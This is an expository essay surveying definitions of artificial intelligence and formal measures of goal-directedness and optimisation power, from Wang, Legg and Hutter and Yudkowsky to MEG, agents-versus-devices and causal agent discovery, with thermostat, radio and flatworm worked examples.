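Intelligence can be defined by the problems a machine solves, such as finding a route like the one a person finds to the same destination. This definition is useful to designers because they can easily choose a problem and measure progress on it. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, for example, proposed an "employment test", which measures the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. But it is hard to say which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, AI is just another name for automation. If intelligence is required only for problems that humans alone can solve, each problem stops counting as soon as a machine solves it.

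The computer scientist Peter Stone raised another objection in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), a reply to Wang in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that this type of definition seems to limit machines to matching human performance, although game-playing programs had already exceeded it. The formula does do this, because a brilliant chess move that no human would find does not resemble a human action. But Wang says elsewhere that machines may inevitably surpass people on this kind of definition, so the formula is probably narrower than he intended. Requiring the machine's action to solve the problem at least as well as the human's would fix this. Humans would then affect only the choice of problems and the pass mark.

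*Function-AI* compares the rules that turn problems into solutions, instead of the solutions themselves:

aᵢᶜ = fᶜ(pᵢᶜ), aⱼᴴ = fᴴ(pⱼᴴ), fᶜ ≈ fᴴ.

Intelligence can be defined by its functions, so that a person planning a walk and a machine planning a delivery round are doing the same kind of thing. AI textbooks mostly follow this approach, with chapters on searching, reasoning, learning and planning. Only the list of functions comes from humans. A designer can take one function, define it exactly, write an algorithm for it and demonstrate that it works. The difficulty comes in combining the parts. Researchers usually define learning, for example, as a procedure that turns training data into a finished model. In people, learning is closely tied to other mental processes, so a module built to the textbook definition may not fit with the rest.

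*Principle-AI* applies the comparison to the agent's entire history:

Aᶜ = Fᶜ(Pᶜ), Aᴴ = Fᴴ(Pᴴ), Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ.

In this type of definition, a function F maps a system's whole stream of experience to its whole stream of behaviour. If a machine has been caught in traffic by the station and a person hasn't, only the machine should start to avoid the station. AIXI is of this type, and so is Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a definition gives the designer one aim for every part of the system. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, doubted that anything as messy as intelligence had such a neat explanation. Wang concedes that most people won't be convinced until someone builds a system from a definition of this type and others recognise it as intelligent.

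How closely Principle-AI ties intelligence to humans depends on what "≈" means. If Fᶜ and Fᴴ have to be nearly the same function, a machine with a person's experiences would do what that person did, so the definition would still use a human as its model. It avoids this only if "≈" means that both functions satisfy some stated principle, such as making the best use of past experience. But then a designer can check the machine against the principle directly, without H.

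### Three roles for the human case

Humans can be the source of the idea behind a definition, a test case that the definition must get right, or part of its content. These roles are easy to confuse, and a critic may call a definition human-centred because humans play any one of them. To check whether humans are part of the content, we can ask whether anyone could apply the definition if humans had never existed. Without humans, nobody could run Turing's game or calculate an IQ score, which requires comparison with a human population.

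Universal intelligence passes this check even though its source is human. Legg and Hutter identified features common to experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, such as interacting with an environment and succeeding at goals, and derived from them a formula about agents, environments and rewards. Chen reports that they collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. The formula would give every agent the same score even if the experts turned out to have been describing another species.

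Starting from humans can still bias the result. Wang points out that psychologists use the concept of intelligence mainly to study differences between people, so they have no reason to mention what all people share, such as limited time and knowledge. A definition drawn from their accounts could therefore leave out something essential. Such an omission would be a reason to correct the definition, but would not make it a definition of human intelligence.

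The second role is also mostly harmless. Wang wants a definition to take the human mind as its most typical example, and *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Crosby and Shevlin, 2020), another of the published replies, defends him on this point. It acknowledges the worry that anchoring a definition to humans could hide many other possible kinds of intelligence, but notes that he uses humans as examples, not as the sole judges of what counts. Requiring that humans qualify as intelligent rules out a few definitions but doesn't determine which other systems qualify.

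The test case matters more if it includes a ranking. Chen argues against defining intelligence as efficiency in learning partly because some machines learn certain tasks much faster than people do. Humans would then count as far less intelligent than AI, which Chen rejects as contrary to the prevailing view. But someone who rejects every definition on which machines outrank people has decided the result of the comparison before making it. Humans then determine the content of the definition even if it never mentions them. So only the third role defeats the aim directly, but the second can also defeat it if the test covers more than whether humans are intelligent at all.

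### Objections to Wang's definition

Stone doesn't think the field needs a single definition. He wants researchers to work with many definitions at once and to change them as knowledge and tools improve, and he denies that research tied to none of them is misguided. This conflicts with Wang's view less than it seems to, because Wang also says there is no one correct working definition. But Wang considers some definitions better than others and worries about treating incompatible projects as a single field.

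Stone also argues that Wang's one-sentence definition fails Carnap's requirement of exactness, because a reader needs the two and a half pages of explanation that follow to understand it. Length alone seems a weak objection, since even an exact formula needs its symbols explained. But Stone is right that "adapt to its environment" does not by itself specify what beliefs, actions or tasks the system must have.

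Crosby and Shevlin's objection concerns similarity: they describe two kinds of system that seem intelligent but might not meet Wang's definition. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks anything it needs. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something very impressive but copes badly with scarcity, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They suggest that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because without our culture and technology we would struggle to find food or build a shelter.

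Wang could reply that his assumption of insufficient knowledge applies to a system's overall situation and not to each task. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and answer that we would still call an expert intelligent even if they had abundant knowledge in every domain. They keep insufficiency as the unifying theme of the definition but want to give more weight to solving complex tasks. This would bring the definition closer to ordinary usage but also bring back the question of which tasks count.

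### Prediction and benefit

Chen applies Carnap's requirements to six existing definitions in order to find one that allows a fair comparison between humans and machines.

| Intelligence as | What Chen finds in its favour | Main fault, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Easy to test, and very useful in human psychology | Developers can train a machine for the test alone |
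| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how researchers measure progress in AI | What counts as complex varies with the solver |
| Maximising reward | Simple | The same reward may matter more to one subject than to another |
| Adapting to environments | Simple, with wide support among experts | It seems to include viruses and bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Easy to test | Many studies find that children learn better than adults |
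| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Weather forecasting systems would qualify |

Chen places Legg and Hutter's definition in the fourth row along with Wang's, and considers prediction the most promising of the six. But two people who both foresee rain are equally intelligent under a definition based on prediction alone, even if only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. For example, if two people both expect a good olive harvest, one might use less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply in advance and makes a fortune renting them out. The second person benefits more from the same prediction and so counts as more intelligent.

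Prediction can be "spontaneous", as when someone works out the consequences of a plan without an outside prompt, or "reactive", as when someone dodges a truck. Benefiting involves thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be. Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or the ability to benefit.

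This verdict is hard to reconcile with Chen's examples. Chen illustrates the definition with chess players who predict the results of their moves, and mentions chess programs as a familiar example of assigning values to positions. A program that does both would fail the definition only if winning doesn't count as a benefit to the program. Chen admits that benefit is partly subjective, since whether an animal is intelligent to lick its wound depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps it heal. "Benefit" therefore seems to have the same fault as "memory", because it may mean one thing for a person and another for a machine. Chen rates the definition highly for exactness because it closely matches how humans predict, but that match is a kind of similarity, and it moves the definition back towards a human model.

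### Five test systems

People and sorting programs are easy cases for the similarity requirement. The following five systems are harder cases, and ordinary usage suggests whether most of them count as intelligent.

- **A thermostat:** Hardly anyone would call a thermostat intelligent for switching on the heating when a room gets cold.
- **A ball rolling into a valley:** Nobody would call the ball intelligent for reaching the bottom.
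- **Natural selection:** Most people would say that natural selection is not intelligent, although it produced intelligent animals.
- **A lookup table that plays perfect chess:** Most people would deny that the table is intelligent once they learned that it only looks up a stored move for each position.
- **A current language model:** People disagree about whether it is intelligent, and ordinary usage gives no settled verdict.

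## Identifying the system and its goals

McCarthy defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. To apply this definition to a thermostat, a rolling ball or a language model, someone must first specify where the system ends and what its goals are. The organisers of a chess tournament settle both questions in advance, by counting whoever chooses the moves as the player and checkmate as the goal. Nobody has settled them for an animal, a machine of unknown origin, or a trained model whose developers never specified its goals.

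Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, so a system's behaviour alone does not determine its goals. We can always assign a utility of 1 to what the system does and 0 to anything else. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley then gets the highest possible utility, but so does a ball that catches in a bush halfway down, because we can write a function that gives 1 to stopping there. If we choose functions this way, every system achieves its goals perfectly, and we learn nothing about a system from the statement that it achieves its goals.

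MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any measure of how far a system pursues goals must exclude utility functions that merely fit what the system happened to do. A measure can do this by allowing only goals that concern something other than the system's own actions, or by penalising complicated utility functions. The result can depend heavily on which restriction is used.

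### A machine with no known purpose

In 2008 Yudkowsky described a case in which people seem to recognise intelligence without knowing any goal. A traveller on an alien planet finds a metal machine with superconducting cables that carry large currents and dozens of turning gears that mesh perfectly. The traveller doesn't know what the machine is for but feels sure that something designed it. This is awkward for Yudkowsky's view of intelligence as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, because the traveller doesn't know the target.

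Yudkowsky explained that the traveller does assume the designer's goals are regular, meaning that they don't change at random from one moment or place to the next. A designer whose goals last will usually want parts that last, and metal keeps its shape. A designer who generates force in one place and uses it in another needs something to carry it, and most randomly shaped pieces of metal would jam or fly apart. Gears therefore solve a problem that arises in pursuing many different final goals, and the traveller can see that someone has solved it without knowing the designer's final goal. Yudkowsky accepted that not every possible mind has regular goals. But if an alien's goals changed like the static on a television screen, its actions would look like static too, and nobody could detect that it had achieved anything.

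One reader of Yudkowsky's argument objected that evolution has also produced gears and electrical conductors, without any intelligence. This is correct. Yudkowsky's broader term, "optimization process", covers natural selection as well as intelligent design, so the traveller can conclude from the meshed gears at most that some such process shaped the machine. Another reader said that a good bomb flies apart, so parts that hold together are a sign of good design only if holding together serves the purpose. Yudkowsky can reply that durable parts serve most lasting goals better, but his inference is then only probable.

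Other readers argued that the traveller relies on knowing what nature produces on its own. One example was a salt crystal shaped like a perfect twelve-faced dodecahedron. It is far easier to describe than a pile of mud, but it suggests a maker and the mud doesn't, because salt naturally forms cubes. Someone who didn't know this would have no reason to find the crystal surprising.

A ball rolling downhill behaves as if its goal were to be as low as possible. That goal is perfectly regular, but gravity already explains why the ball goes down. We therefore need to compare how probable the evidence would be if something with regular goals had produced it with how probable it would be if nothing with such goals had.

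### Devices and agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between different ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

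A falling stone is a poor candidate for a description in terms of goals. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A better candidate is the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at go is easy to state.

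*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats this choice as a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs over some period, then compares how well two kinds of hypothesis predict the outputs.

A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what has happened so far. The observer lists the possible devices, gives each a weight w, and averages the probabilities that they assign to the recorded outputs:

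M(device) = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d), summed over devices d.

An *agent* hypothesis predicts the outputs indirectly, by way of a utility function u. The observer works out which actions would best serve u in the system's environment, and supposes that the system takes one of those actions except for occasional errors. Averaging over the possible utility functions gives

M(agent) = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, u).

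If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

The weights stop the agent hypothesis from being empty. A utility function tailored to one record of behaviour is one of an enormous number, so it gets very little weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each utility function by the length of the program that computes it, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments.

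In the experiments, a triangle moved about a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons, and each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. The devices could react only to the square in front and to the triangle's last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis gave its path a probability more than a hundred million times higher than the agent hypothesis did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability was about 900 times higher under the agent hypothesis. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, so it doesn't require perfect performance.

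The method depends on goals being fairly regular. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another before reaching it. When agents had to keep a single goal throughout, the device hypothesis predicted this path better than the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t, so that changes became less likely over time, and the agent hypothesis did much better. This is close to a formal version of Yudkowsky's assumption that goals persist.

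### A thermostat on the knife edge

Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance made sense. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" because two descriptions of it are about equally simple: it turns on the heater when the temperature is too low, or it tries to keep the temperature near the setting.

A simplified version of their method, in which neither devices nor agents make errors, gives this result exactly. Suppose a thermostat reads either "cold" or "warm" and switches a heater on or off. There are four possible devices:

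- on for both readings;
- off for both readings;
- on when cold and off when warm;
- off when cold and on when warm.

Each device gets a weight of 1/4. The observer then sees ten cold readings, each with the heater on, and ten warm readings, each with the heater off. Only one of the four devices predicts this record, and it does so with certainty, so M(device) = 1/4.

Suppose the observer also considers four goals: making the room as hot as possible, as cold as possible, as close to the setting as possible, or as far from it as possible. Exactly one of the four switching patterns is optimal for each goal, so M(agent) is also 1/4. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half, and would stay there after a thousand more readings.

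The probability depends heavily on the observer's list of goals, however. If the observer considers only the goal of staying close to the setting, M(agent) is 1 and the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If the observer considers ten equally weighted goals, only one of which fits, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or about 29%. The thermostat behaves identically in all three cases. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, describing the probability as subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

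### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal hypothesis with pure chance instead of a list of devices. They call the resulting number *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), and it measures how far a system pursues a goal.

To calculate it, an investigator chooses a decision and a utility function that depends on something the decision might affect. For each level of success that is possible on that utility function, the investigator finds the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies serve as models of a system that pursues the goal with more or less skill, and the randomness keeps them from assuming anything else about it. The investigator then picks the model that best predicts the real system and measures how much better it does than a uniform guess. For a single decision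 with n possible actions,

MEG = maximum over models of the average of [ln P(action | model) − ln(1/n)],

and for several decisions the terms in brackets add up.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" uses the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The same calculation works for a faulty thermostat that makes the right choice 80% of the time, if cold and warm readings are equally common. The best model gives the right choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess between on and off scores ln(1/2), or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the thermostat's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A thermostat that always chooses correctly has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that switches at random has a MEG of 0.

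The measure has several sensible properties. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the score for any goal about the room's temperature drops to 0, because the system can no longer affect the temperature and so can't pursue a goal about it. Surprisingly, a thermostat whose crossed wires make it always choose wrongly also scores 0.69. This is because MacDermott and colleagues measure whether performance could be an accident, and consistent failure is as hard to explain by chance as consistent success. They mention that adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two cases.

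A bigger difficulty arises when the investigator doesn't know the goal. MEG is then the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. A heater jammed in the "on" position scores 0 for the goal of keeping the room close to the setting. But if the class includes every utility function of the room's temperature, it also includes "the hotter the better", which predicts the jammed heater perfectly. The heater then scores 0.69, the same as a working thermostat. Restricting goals to things outside the system's own actions rules out some empty goals, but not this one.

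MacDermott and colleagues point out that if a system's goals can be about its own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. This is why they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

Experiments with MEG show that the best-predicting goal may also differ from the one the designer set. An agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers calculated its best possible behaviour for regions of one to four squares. Measured against the actual reward, MEG fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because more ways of behaving would succeed by chance. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal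 squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the one it had been given.

### Changing what an action does

A jammed heater and a working thermostat can look equally purposeful if we consider only what they do under current conditions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection to Orseau and colleagues in *Discovering Agents*. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow of water, but only by accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

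They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, these figures swap. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn of the change, will start trying to go left.

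The full procedure uses many such experiments. Investigators change one feature of the situation at a time, such as how slippery the ice is, and see whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. They then break some of the causal connections to find out why it changed. If they make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to the changes, which is a demanding assumption for real animals and machines.

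The thermostat fails the test. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler that uses the same switch, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

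By the same reasoning, natural selection seems to be part of an agent. If thick fur began to harm animals instead of keeping them alive, later generations would have less of it. The test detects adaptation to consequences, so it doesn't resolve the reader's objection that evolution produces gears too.

It also has an unexpected result for many trained programs. A policy learned from rewards usually stops adapting once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program. Language models may be an exception. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because we can tell them that their actions will have different effects, and we can tell a language model the same thing. If it then acts differently without further training, it passes at least that part of the test.

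MacDermott and colleagues criticise the causal test, which some of them also worked on, for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for relying on an undefined distinction. The test works only if the investigator has labelled some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". They show that the mouse's situation can be drawn with or without these labels, and that the test finds an agent in one drawing but not in the other. They concede that MEG may not hold up when circumstances change, and that experiments like Kenton's might help to separate a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to predict its behaviour. They also prove that, when a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, MEG is at least as high for the intermediate outcome. For example, if an agent does something tomorrow only to achieve a goal next week, MEG will be at least as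 high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's. MEG therefore can't separate means from ends in such cases, which the causal test is designed to do.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of agency in AI systems on the causal definition. By contrast, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether something is an agent, because circumstances may hide what a system can do. For example, the best poker player can lose through bad luck. The paper holds that a thermostat merely reacts, because nothing inside it evaluates alternative possibilities.

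### Where the system ends

All three methods assume a boundary around the system. Orseau and colleagues explicitly start from "a clearly identified system". MacDermott and colleagues have the investigator specify the decisions and the outcomes they might serve. Kenton and colleagues' method can identify which variables are decisions, but only among those the investigator has chosen to include.

The choice of what to include in the model can change which goals and decisions the procedure identifies. Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model leaves out an agent's real goal, the procedure will label the causes of that goal as goals instead. For example, suppose the system is the thermostat together with its designers, who care only about the comfort of the people in the room. An investigator who measures temperature but not comfort will conclude that the designers care about temperature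 for its own sake. Similarly, if the model leaves out the real decision, the procedure will label its effects as decisions.

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail a description includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram of the system shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent, and the researchers regard both diagrams as accurate. Their procedure also merges a human and a robot into one agent if the two have the same goal, which the researchers consider an error.

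The main claim of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) is that whether a system has agency depends on the frame of reference we choose. The paper starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. We can draw a thermostat's boundary and describe its goal in several ways, so whether it meets these conditions depends on which we choose. The answer isn't arbitrary, because we can state the frame we are using. Physicists can agree on a train's speed once they have said what they are measuring it against, and an evaluator of a language model can likewise specify whether the system is the network alone or the network together with its instructions and the tools it can use.

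### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG measures only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to MacDermott's definition than others. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and conclude that the definition makes the mouse goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MEG is 0 in this case. They reply that every possible behaviour would then score 0. That is true, but giving the mouse a score of 0 is hardly attributing a goal to it.

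Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger? Similarly, the thermostat might be said to control the temperature of the room or only that of its own sensor. In an ordinary house the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. A candle under the sensor would distinguish them, because the heater would stay off while the room got cold. Experiments can therefore settle some of these questions, but only when the investigator has thought of both descriptions, and one can always draw further distinctions.

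MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside the system might help, although they consider such methods immature. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a simple version, training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. That program did no better than chance. This shows that a network's goal need not be visible in its raw numbers, but a more careful analysis might still find it.

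Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to them. They accept that the existing measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Their position is fairly similar to that of Orseau and colleagues, who never claimed that their probability was objective, and that of MacDermott and colleagues, who say that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides.

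Applying such measures to language models raises a further problem, because a system that pursues a goal incompetently can look like one that doesn't pursue it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and others that tries to separate the two. The researchers use controlled tests to estimate what a model can do, then work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, so that they can judge how willing the model is to use them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the actions of language-model agents moving towards a goal on a grid with the optimal actions. The agents chose optimal actions less often as the grids grew larger and the obstacles denser. This decline doesn't by itself show that the agents were less committed to the goal on the harder grids, since they may simply have been worse at finding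 the way.

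## Measuring success at one goal in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to score how well a system achieved a given goal. The score is based on how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been if nothing had been working towards the goal. He used probability so that the score would apply equally to a person, a program or an alien.

The calculation needs a *ranking* of the possible outcomes, from best to worst according to the goal. It also needs a *baseline*, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimisation. The *optimisation power* of an outcome x is then

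optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline probability. Each extra bit means that chance would do as well only half as often, so 10 bits is one in 1,024 and 20 bits is about one in a million. Yudkowsky took logarithms because the probabilities quickly become tiny. Nobody could expect a trillion random rearrangements of the letters in a book to include a play as good as Shakespeare's.

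Suppose an old radio has ten two-way switches on the back, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. Its owner wants a clear sound and finds the fourth-best setting. If the baseline makes all settings equally likely, the probability of doing at least this well is 4/1,024, or one in 256, and her score is 8 bits. If the baseline is instead how the factory sets the switches, and half of all untouched radios already have one of those four settings, the probability is one half and the same result scores only 1 bit.

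The score also depends on the ranking. A neighbour who hates the radio ranks the settings in the opposite order, so for him 1,021 of the 1,024 settings are at least as good as the one she found. If all settings are equally likely, the outcome scores 0.004 bits for his goal.

A single high score may also be luck, since setting the switches at random will score 8 bits or more once in every 256 attempts on average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it might produce. In the radio example, random setting averages about 1.4 bits, because good outcomes score highly and none can score below zero. A method has to average more than that to do better than chance.

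### Choosing the baseline

We could get the baseline for the radio from the factory's records, but most problems have no such records. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the baseline includes every possible state of the world, pressing the first button scores vastly more than pressing the second, although both are equally easy to press. If the baseline is someone pressing a button at random, choosing the better button scores 1 bit. The reader concluded that finding the right baseline was essentially the whole problem, which seems right because the rest of the calculation is simple.

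The choice of baseline can also reintroduce humans as the standard. Yudkowsky pointed out that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find them. In effect, they use effortless human performance as the baseline. A robot that crosses a cluttered room gets almost no credit, and one that bumps into a chair seems worse than useless. He thought this was one reason people kept saying AI had made no progress.

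Using only a ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Utilities contain this information, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and the score shouldn't depend on them. Measuring every utility from the worst outcome solves that problem, but it makes the score depend on which outcome is the worst on the list, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

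Yudkowsky also treated a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser had been at work. But a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser was there. This holds even though chance would produce a score that high only once in 1,024 times.

### What breadth and efficiency add

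Optimisation power doesn't measure how important an outcome is. If a single switch decides whether the world survives, and it is equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly scores 1 bit. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two conditions to optimisation power.

"Cross-domain" requires success at many kinds of problem. Deep Blue steered chess games towards very small targets but could do nothing outside chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky added that a narrow optimiser is easy to defeat from outside its domain. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table, and its chess search could not have prevented this. Yudkowsky didn't require success in every possible world, because most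 possible worlds have no regularities that any optimiser could use.

"Efficient" means that a system scores lower if it uses more resources to reach the same outcome. Suppose each of the radio's switches affects the sound independently. Someone who flips one switch at a time and keeps each change that helps will find the best setting after listening 11 times, once at the start and once for each switch. Someone who tries settings at random will need to listen 1,024 times on average. Both reach a 10-bit outcome. MIRI's working definition of intelligence divides optimisation power by the resources used, which gives about 0.9 bits per listen for the first method and 0.01 for the second. MIRI admits that the definition is still vague, and doesn't specify how to compare time with memory or energy.

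One contributor to the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power* considered a separate penalty for computing resources unnecessary, because the score already accounts for them implicitly. That is true if the resources used affect the outcome. If the radio's owner wants to hear a concert and is still testing switches when it ends, she gets a poor outcome. But if she only wants the radio to end up on a good setting, the slow method scores as well as the fast one.

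### Natural selection as an optimiser

The formula requires a ranking of outcomes but doesn't require a mind to hold that ranking, so we can apply it to natural selection. The usual ranking is by how many surviving descendants an animal's genes tend to produce. Suppose a species has ten genes with two versions each, and one version of each gene leads to slightly more descendants. Mutation produces both versions at random, but after many generations of selection, nearly every animal has all ten better versions. If the baseline treats the 1,024 combinations as equally likely, selection has achieved 10 bits, as much as the person who found the best setting on the radio.

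Nothing predicted the result at any stage. This lack of foresight limits what selection can produce. Suppose two changes together would help an animal, but either alone would harm it. An engineer who understood this could make both changes at once, but selection will usually eliminate the first before the second appears.

The score doesn't reflect how hard a target is to find. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that climbing a single hill seems to take less skill than finding the highest of many peaks, even when the two targets are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't trying to describe how hard a problem is for a particular kind of search. Possibilities that are close together for a human designer may be far apart for natural selection working on DNA, so a problem can be easy for one and hard for the other.

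Yudkowsky thought natural selection met the cross-domain condition, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But he considered it extremely inefficient, because it tests designs by building them and letting them live or die, while a person can rule out a class of designs by reasoning. He described it as design with an intelligence of zero, but if intelligence is optimisation power divided by resources, selection should get a very small positive score.

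*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more favorable to evolution, and suggests that the evolution of life might be seen as a remarkable instance of problem-solving. Someone who holds this view could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about the resources evolution uses, and disagree mainly about how heavily they should count.

### Search efficiency in living systems

The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn a similar idea into a number that can apply to cells and tissues as well as to animals with brains. They fix the goal and compare the costs of reaching it. Their *search efficiency* is

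K = log₁₀(average cost of blind search / average cost of the system's own search).

The blind search is a random walk with the same possible moves, the same constraints and the same effort per move. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional unit means that the system needs a tenth as much effort relative to the blind search. If we measure the effort of tuning the radio in listens, and the blind search tries a random setting each time, the methodical owner has a K of log₁₀(1,024/11), or about 2.

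Chis-Ciure and Levin first apply the measure to *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. They take its travel time to be 100 seconds. For the blind search, they imagine a cell that crawls at random. They estimate its time by dividing the squared distance by a measured coefficient of random movement, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. This gives 250 to 333 minutes, which is 150 to 200 times as long, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common version of the formula halves the blind time and lowers K by 0.3, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

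Their second example is a flatworm that regrows its head. Barium chloride destroys the heads of about 83% of *Dugesia japonica* flatworms within 72 hours. By day 37, these worms have grown new heads that tolerate barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new head and an ordinary one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a coordinated change in just ten of them, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. Comparing that time with the worms' 37 days gives a K of about 21.

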